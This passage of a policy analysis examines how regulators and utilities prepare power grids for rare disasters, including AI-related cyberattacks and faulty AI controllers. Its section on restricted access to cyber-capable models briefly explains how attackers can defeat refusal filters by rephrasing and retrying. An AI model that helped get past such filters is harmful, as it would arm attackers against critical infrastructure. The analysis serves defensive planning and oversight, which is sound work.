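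The Supreme Court was stricter four years later, when it struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the regulator had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. According to the lead opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The opinion did not require scientific certainty and allowed regulators to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

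The Supreme Court has also sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, as Phillips-Robins notes. *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) is an example. Nuclear regulators had assumed that stored waste would release no radiation, and the Court accepted this, reasoning partly that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

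Courts have set some limits on that freedom. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that nuclear regulators could not omit terrorism from an environmental review of a waste storage site in California merely because they could not calculate the chance of an attack. In 2009 another appeals court declined to require a similar review for a nuclear plant in New Jersey. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency could not avoid deciding whether greenhouse gases endanger the public only because some uncertainty about climate change remained.

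These decisions suggest that an agency could regulate an AI risk without proving its exact probability, as long as the law allowed it and the agency explained its reasoning. Legal authority has become harder to establish. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that tried to license AI models under a decades-old statute would therefore face a serious legal challenge, even if its break-even analysis was sound. A rule about manual controls at power stations would be easier to defend in court if it came from a regulator that Congress had already put in charge of grid reliability.

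## Precautions for infrastructure and how they are justified

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which Congress put in charge of grid reliability, already requires US utilities to prepare for one kind of rare disaster, a severe solar storm. Those rules are older than any law on advanced AI. Measures that deal with AI or cyberattacks are newer, and many are voluntary or unfinished.

Most of these measures are meant to prevent a failure. The last three in the table are meant to shorten the recovery when prevention fails.

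| Measure | Extreme event | Main effect | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-storm standard | A once-in-a-century storm | Prevents collapse | Yes |
| Limits on AI in control systems | A faulty or hijacked AI controller | Prevents failure | In Montana, and in the EU from December 2027 |
| Restricted access to AI models | Attackers using AI against many targets | Prevents failure | No, companies choose |
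| Order of June 2026 | The same | Prevents failure | Not for private operators |
| Order of August 2026 | Sabotage or supply cuts through foreign equipment | Prevents failure | Yes, once officials apply it |
| Manual operation | Loss of the control computers | Shortens recovery | Rarely |
| Restart drills | A total blackout | Shortens recovery | Partly |
| Spare transformers | Destruction of many transformers | Shortens recovery | No |

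### The once-in-a-century solar storm

In a solar storm, charged particles from the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives currents through the ground, and these enter power lines through the earth connections of large transformers. The currents can overheat the transformers. They also raise the grid's demand for reactive power, and may cause protective devices to disconnect the equipment that supplies it. In March 1989, a storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left some 6 million people without power for roughly nine hours.

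In 2013 FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, to choose a benchmark storm and give technical reasons for the choice. NERC chose what FERC describes as a "1-in-100 year" event. FERC approved the first version of the standard in September 2016, in *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016). FERC justified the standard, then and in a later rule, on the grounds that such storms could have "severe, wide-spread impacts" on the grid. A storm with a 1% chance each year has about a 33% chance of occurring at least once during a transformer's 40-year working life.

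The benchmark is an electric field along the ground, which planners adjust for each location:

E = 8 × α × β volts per kilometre

Here α depends on distance from the magnetic pole and β on how well the local rock conducts electricity. α is about 1 at a magnetic latitude of 60°, about 0.3 at 50° and about 0.1 at 40°. Suppose a hypothetical line is 200 km long, with a resistance of 10 ohms in each of its three phases and β equal to 1. At 60°, the benchmark storm puts 1,600 volts across the line and drives 160 amperes through each phase. At 50°, the current is about 50 amperes per phase. The owner must check a transformer for overheating if the benchmark storm would send 75 amperes or more through each phase, so this line would require the check at 60° but not at 50°.

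The current version, NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, requires grid planners to simulate the storm at least every five years, at both high and low demand. In the simulation, the grid must not suffer voltage collapse, cascading failure or uncontrolled islanding. It may lose some generators, and operators may cut off some customers to save the rest, as they did in Texas in 2021. Planners whose grid fails have a year to write a plan to fix it. They then have two years to change procedures and four to install equipment, unless they get an extension for delays they cannot control.

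To apply this test, engineers only have to agree on the storm and on what counts as failure, without estimating the cost of a blackout. Like Value at Risk, though, the test is flawed because it ignores everything beyond the cut-off. A grid passes if it survives the benchmark storm, even if a slightly stronger storm would destroy half its transformers.

The cut-off is open to dispute. NERC's drafting team had averaged magnetic readings over 500 km by 500 km squares, which smooths out local peaks. FERC told NERC to stop relying only on averages, and NERC added a second test with a field 50% stronger. New Zealand's grid planners use a reference storm about four times as intense as NERC's benchmark, and consider it consistent with British estimates of a once-in-100-to-200-year event. Two countries can therefore prepare for storms of similar stated rarity but very different strength.

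PolicyRisk's *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension* gives FERC's estimate of the paperwork cost as about $5 million a year across 1,965 utilities and other organisations, or some $2,500 each. If the standard prevented half the damage from the benchmark storm, it would recoup this cost as long as that storm would otherwise cause at least $1 billion in damage. The estimate leaves out new equipment, which could cost far more. FERC also confirmed that companies could recover prudent compliance costs, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC approves transmission GMD reliability standard* (2016). In practice, electricity customers usually pay these costs.

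There is little evidence yet that the standard works. The geomagnetic storm of May 2024, the strongest in about twenty years, caused no major blackout in North America, but readings from New Zealand suggest that it was less than half as intense as NERC's benchmark. The duties to correct weaknesses took effect only on 1 January 2024, and that July the consultancy Archer reported in *TPL-007-4* (2024) that auditors had not yet examined any of its clients. A utility that finished its plan on the day the duties took effect has until January 2028 to install new equipment, nearly 15 years after FERC's original order.

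That pace would be a serious problem for a standard on AI attacks, because a benchmark attack based on current AI systems might be out of date before the first five-yearly study. Attackers can also look for whatever the benchmark leaves out, whereas solar storms don't adapt to a utility's defences, and scientists can estimate them from decades of magnetic readings. The ban on particular outcomes would transfer better. A regulator could require, for instance, that the sudden loss or misbehaviour of any one AI model not cause a cascading failure. Engineers could test for this without knowing how likely the model was to fail.

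### Keeping AI away from the controls

The extreme event here is an AI system damaging equipment, either by mistake or because an attacker has taken it over. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

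The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI or could use an established tool instead. If operators do use AI, the agencies advise them to test it away from live equipment, keep a person responsible for decisions, and make sure they can switch it off without stopping the plant. They also advise against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions in these systems. The agencies accept that AI can make a plant more efficient, but they justify these precautions on the practical grounds that it also gives attackers another way in, its behaviour can drift as conditions change, and staff who come to depend on it may lose the skill to run the plant themselves.

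The most useful part of the guidance is about one-way data flow. A plant can send copies of its measurements to an AI system without giving the system any connection for sending commands back. The AI can then recommend closing a valve, but a person has to close it. This limits the worst outcome even if nobody knows how often the AI will fail, so it suits a risk whose probability can't be estimated reliably. The protection is incomplete because staff may follow bad advice, and the operator gives up some speed and efficiency. For example, a controller that balances batteries several times a second would be of little use if a person had to approve each step.

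The guidance is voluntary, but Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 made a narrower duty compulsory. Anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. A plan written to meet federal requirements also counts.

This takes little effort, and it probably achieves little on its own. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, so the law does not stop anyone from connecting a dangerous controller. It also doesn't specify any outcome that the policy must prevent. The law is mainly meant to limit the state's power to restrict people's freedom to own and use computers. Legislators who were suspicious of regulation still thought infrastructure needed its own rule, which is some evidence that this kind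 of precaution has wide support.

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, test its accuracy and security, and design it to keep records automatically and to let a person override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign trained people to supervise it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, largely because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

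In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. Human supervision would cost the user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These are modest sums for a utility, if the estimates are right. But the Commission calculated them for average systems across many industries, so they may not apply to a controller for a national grid, which is not a typical system.

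The Act justifies its duties on the grounds that a failure in these systems could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life. Its coverage has two gaps. A model that only forecasts demand is probably not a safety component, although a bad forecast could leave ten utilities that share the model short of power on the same day. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Grid equipment can stay in service for decades, so a controller sold in November 2027 could be exempt for much of its life.

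### A head start for defenders

Rules on control systems do not weaken attackers. Some AI companies have tried to weaken them by restricting who can use their most capable models.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Under the project, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. POWER Magazine describes a coalition of 12 technology companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government.

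The justification is that attackers will soon have similar tools, so defenders should repair as much as they can before then. The head of Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the coalition, said that within months such abilities would be "available to anyone with a credit card and compute". His company sells defences against these attacks, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast.

The benefit of a head start depends on how quickly a system's owner can install a repair. In a hypothetical example, attackers get an equally capable model six months after defenders do.

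| Months | Web browser | Office server | Substation controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find the flaw and write a repair | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| To install it everywhere | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Head start | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Time exposed to attackers** | **0** | **0** | **15** |

Doubling the head start to a year would still leave the controller exposed for nine months. These numbers are invented, but controllers do take longer to update than ordinary office software. POWER Magazine points out that updating equipment in substations and power stations often requires a planned outage, help from the manufacturer and regulatory approval, which can take months or years. The infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm may therefore benefit least from a head start, although repairing office software still blocks one common route to the controllers.

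There is good evidence that the model can find flaws. Anthropic reported thousands of previously unknown ones, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The Linux Foundation said such models can also write usable fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who had been sceptical, agreed that some of the fixes were good.

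Evidence that this has made a power grid safer would have to come from utilities reporting how many flaws they had, how many repairs they had installed and how long that took. Counting discoveries is not enough, because a flaw is most dangerous after someone finds it and before the last user repairs it. Anthropic promised to publish lessons and practical recommendations within 90 days.

The organisations left out are mostly small. A rural water company is unlikely to be among the 150, and it may run equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists to patch it. The company benefits indirectly when a large supplier fixes software they both use. CSIS also points out that Anthropic has kept most of the flaws it found secret, which protects users while repairs are under way but leaves the owners of other networks unaware they are exposed. Smaller companies struggle to keep up even with ordinary warnings,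 because some of the services that share them have lost public funding and started to charge fees.

Anthropic initially withheld the whole of Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI restricted only the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber abilities. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, it made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Customers can therefore use the model for other work immediately. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access to the full functions over time through a programme called Daybreak.

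This approach depends on telling attackers from defenders, though both often make the same requests. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 advanced requests come from attackers, and a filter refuses 99% of those but also 5% of legitimate ones. It blocks 99 requests from attackers and 4,995 from defenders, or about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Checking the identity of trusted users reduces the number of legitimate requests refused, but it favours large organisations with security staff who can apply, and leaves out the same small utilities as before.

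If a single success could be catastrophic, refusing 99% of attackers' requests may not be enough, because an attacker can rephrase the request and try again. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Companies also watch for users who keep trying, and this monitoring may matter more than the refusals. Neither measure would work against someone who stole the model, so the head start also depends on the developer's security.

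### Sharing flaws before attackers find them

The US government tried to widen access with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The order required the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, which AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search so that teams do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work, confirms that the flaws are real, and decides which repairs should go out first.

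The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Glasswing and OpenAI's restrictions are likely to leave out many such organisations.

Under a separate voluntary scheme, the NSA uses secret tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. It cites innovation and national security as its justification, and does not estimate the chance of a disaster or mention catastrophe.

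The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, welcomed the use of AI in defence. He added that industry and government must be able to produce and install repairs as quickly as AI finds flaws.

Setting priorities could be the clearinghouse's most valuable job. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in a utility's software, of which 20 would let an attacker reach the grid controls, and the utility can fix 100 flaws every three months. If it fixes them in random order, it will on average fix only two of the 20 in the first three months. If the clearinghouse can identify the 20, the utility can fix them all in that time. The utility could also test each update properly, which would reduce the risk of causing an outage by rushing out too many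 at once.

The clearinghouse's list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is itself a danger, because it would be extremely useful to an attacker. The NSA lost control of such a collection when the Shadow Brokers published the exploits later used in WannaCry and NotPetya. The clearinghouse can limit the damage from a leak by holding each flaw for as short a time as possible and by telling each operator only about flaws in its own equipment.

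The order commits no new money to local utilities and depends on available funds. The American Public Power Association runs a related programme, funded by the Energy Department, that assesses the security of its members' office networks and control systems. The association extended the application deadline by a month so that more utilities could take part.

### The August order and "catastrophic effects"

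On 26 August 2026 Trump signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026). The bulk-power system is the network of power stations and high-voltage lines, excluding the local wires that serve homes. The order targets foreign equipment and mentions AI only as one of the industries that have made the country more dependent on electricity.

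The order lets the Secretary of Energy block purchases and installations of foreign-made grid equipment if two conditions hold. First, the equipment, or a part, software or service connected with it, must come from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity". These include the governments of countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and the secretary can add others. Second, the purchase must pose at least one of three risks:

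- an "undue risk" of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption that affects the grid
- an "undue risk of catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure or the economy
- any other "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans

The second test is unusually close to the language of left-tail risk, but the order does not define "undue" or "catastrophic". One official might consider a 1-in-10,000 chance of a months-long blackout undue, while another might accept it. The wording may also make little practical difference, because the secretary can block a purchase under the first or third test without finding that a catastrophe is possible.

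The order gives two justifications. Foreign equipment might contain "digital backdoors" that another government could use to control it remotely, and a trade dispute could cut off supplies of equipment that the US does not make. The second problem is easy to document, given the long waits for transformers, but the public evidence for the first is weaker. In May 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, which convert power from solar panels and batteries for the grid. It did not report that anyone had used them in an attack.

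The secretary can also order owners to isolate, disconnect or remove equipment they already use, after considering reliability and the supply of safe replacements. National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) questions whether the emergency law behind the order allows this when a US utility owns the equipment outright. It also reports that the Energy Department issued one ban under a similar order from 2020, on certain Chinese equipment serving important defence sites. The Biden administration revoked the ban four months later and eventually let the emergency lapse.

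The new order still needs rules to put it into effect. The Energy Department asked for public comments on 9 September, and Mondaq's *DOE Seeks Public Comment On Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) gives 24 December 2026 as the deadline for the rules. In late October, POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) still said the order's effect depended on the department's choices. Until the department makes them, the order mainly creates uncertainty for anyone buying equipment.

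Industry groups support the aim of the restrictions but argue that they should depend on what a device does and can do, rather than where it comes from (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). This objection has merit because a simple metal component from China gives nobody remote access, while an American-made controller with a badly protected internet connection could let in attackers from anywhere. However, a rule based on function would be harder to administer, because officials would have to examine devices instead of checking labels.

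According to Mondaq's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty For Energy Infrastructure Projects*, a smaller pool of suppliers could mean longer waits and significantly higher prices. Longer waits can slow a grid's recovery. Suppose a region has a 0.2% chance each year of losing its transformers to sabotage through foreign equipment, and a 1% chance of losing them to storms, fires or other attacks. If the order banning foreign equipment halves the first risk, the total falls from 1.2% to 1.1%. But if it also lengthens the wait for replacements by more than about 9%, the expected time without power rises. The order would therefore work best if the department restricted the devices that an attacker could control remotely and left other scarce equipment alone.

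### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation is a fallback for when the control computers are lost or corrupted. Staff go to the site, disconnect the computers and operate switches and valves by hand. This does not stop an attack, but it can keep a blackout short.

The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where hackers opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations in December 2015. Staff drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The attackers had also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the utilities operated partly by hand for months. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch cited this recovery when they proposed a law to study simpler backups for automated grid controls. Congress passed it in December 2019 and authorised about $10 million for a pilot programme.

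The main cost of preserving manual operation is staff. Suppose an attack disables remote control at 200 substations, and each trained crew can restore three a day. With 40 crews, restoring them all takes less than two days. If the utility has relied on automation and kept only ten crews, it takes nearly a week. The 30 extra crews look like waste in ordinary years, so a utility under pressure to cut costs is likely to lose them gradually, without ever deciding to abandon manual operation.

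Manual operation also has technical limits. People cannot replace a controller that adjusts equipment many times a second, and some newer machines have no manual controls. Ukraine's older grid may have made its recovery easier. An operator installing AI should therefore find out which parts of the system staff can still run by hand, and check again as equipment and personnel change.

### Practising the restart

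A restart drill prepares for a total blackout, whatever caused it. NERC's restoration standard, EOP-005, requires grid operators to keep a restoration plan and to test each plant they rely on for a black start at least once every three years. They must also train control-room staff every year and, at least every five years, use simulation, testing or a study of a real event to check that the plan would work. The investigators of the Iberian blackout recommended similar tests.

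Testing black-start plants is worthwhile because a region usually needs only a few of them to start. If it relies on three, each with a 60% chance of starting, there is a 6.4% chance that none will. If regular tests and repairs raise each plant's chance to 90%, the chance that none will start falls to 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the plants fail independently, but during the 2021 Texas freeze many black-start plants had problems for the same reason. A test on a mild day would have been a poor guide to how they would perform in the freeze.

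Each test uses fuel and staff time, and the plant may have to stop selling power for a while. Testing the whole plan would mean blacking out a region on purpose, so operators have to rely on simulators and on small sections of the grid that they can safely disconnect. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, came closer to a full rehearsal by having engineers restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, near New York, while another team attacked their computers.

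Drills also need to include the organisations that would have to cooperate. CISA runs a national exercise, Cyber Storm, every two years. The CSIS article recommends the exercise, but warns that CISA is meant to coordinate the response to a major cyberattack and lacks clear authority to direct other departments. The article proposes a physical operations centre where officials from the military, the FBI, the Energy Department and the states could work side by side, because an attack might disable the networks they would otherwise use. Exercises are a good way to discover such problems, but they provide weaker evidence about how long a real recovery would take, because participants know when the exercise will end and usually have electricity.

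### Spare transformers

Utilities keep spare transformers in case more are destroyed than operators can work around. US utilities share some of these spares through industry programmes, including one set up in 2006 in response to the threat of terrorism. In 2017 the Energy Department recommended building on these programmes instead of creating a government stockpile. A spare can take weeks to move because it is so heavy, and it must match the voltage and layout of the transformer it replaces. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved a set of transformers with a more portable design from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week.

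Sharing spare transformers saves money as long as failures are independent, but a shared pool can be far too small for the worst disasters, which destroy many transformers at once. Suppose ten utilities each have a 5% chance of needing a spare in any year. Together they could keep three spares instead of ten, and the chance of needing more than three would be about 0.1% a year. But if a solar storm or a coordinated attack destroys a transformer at every utility, seven of them will have to wait for replacements to be built.

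No single utility has much reason to pay for the other seven, since it would probably never use them and its neighbours would share the benefit. If each costs $10 million and lasts 40 years, all seven cost $1.75 million a year, ignoring storage and interest. If they would shorten a $15 billion blackout enough to avoid a tenth of the loss, they would pay for themselves as long as such blackouts happened more often than about once in 860 years. That rate includes blackouts caused by solar storms, sabotage, fires and faulty AI controllers.
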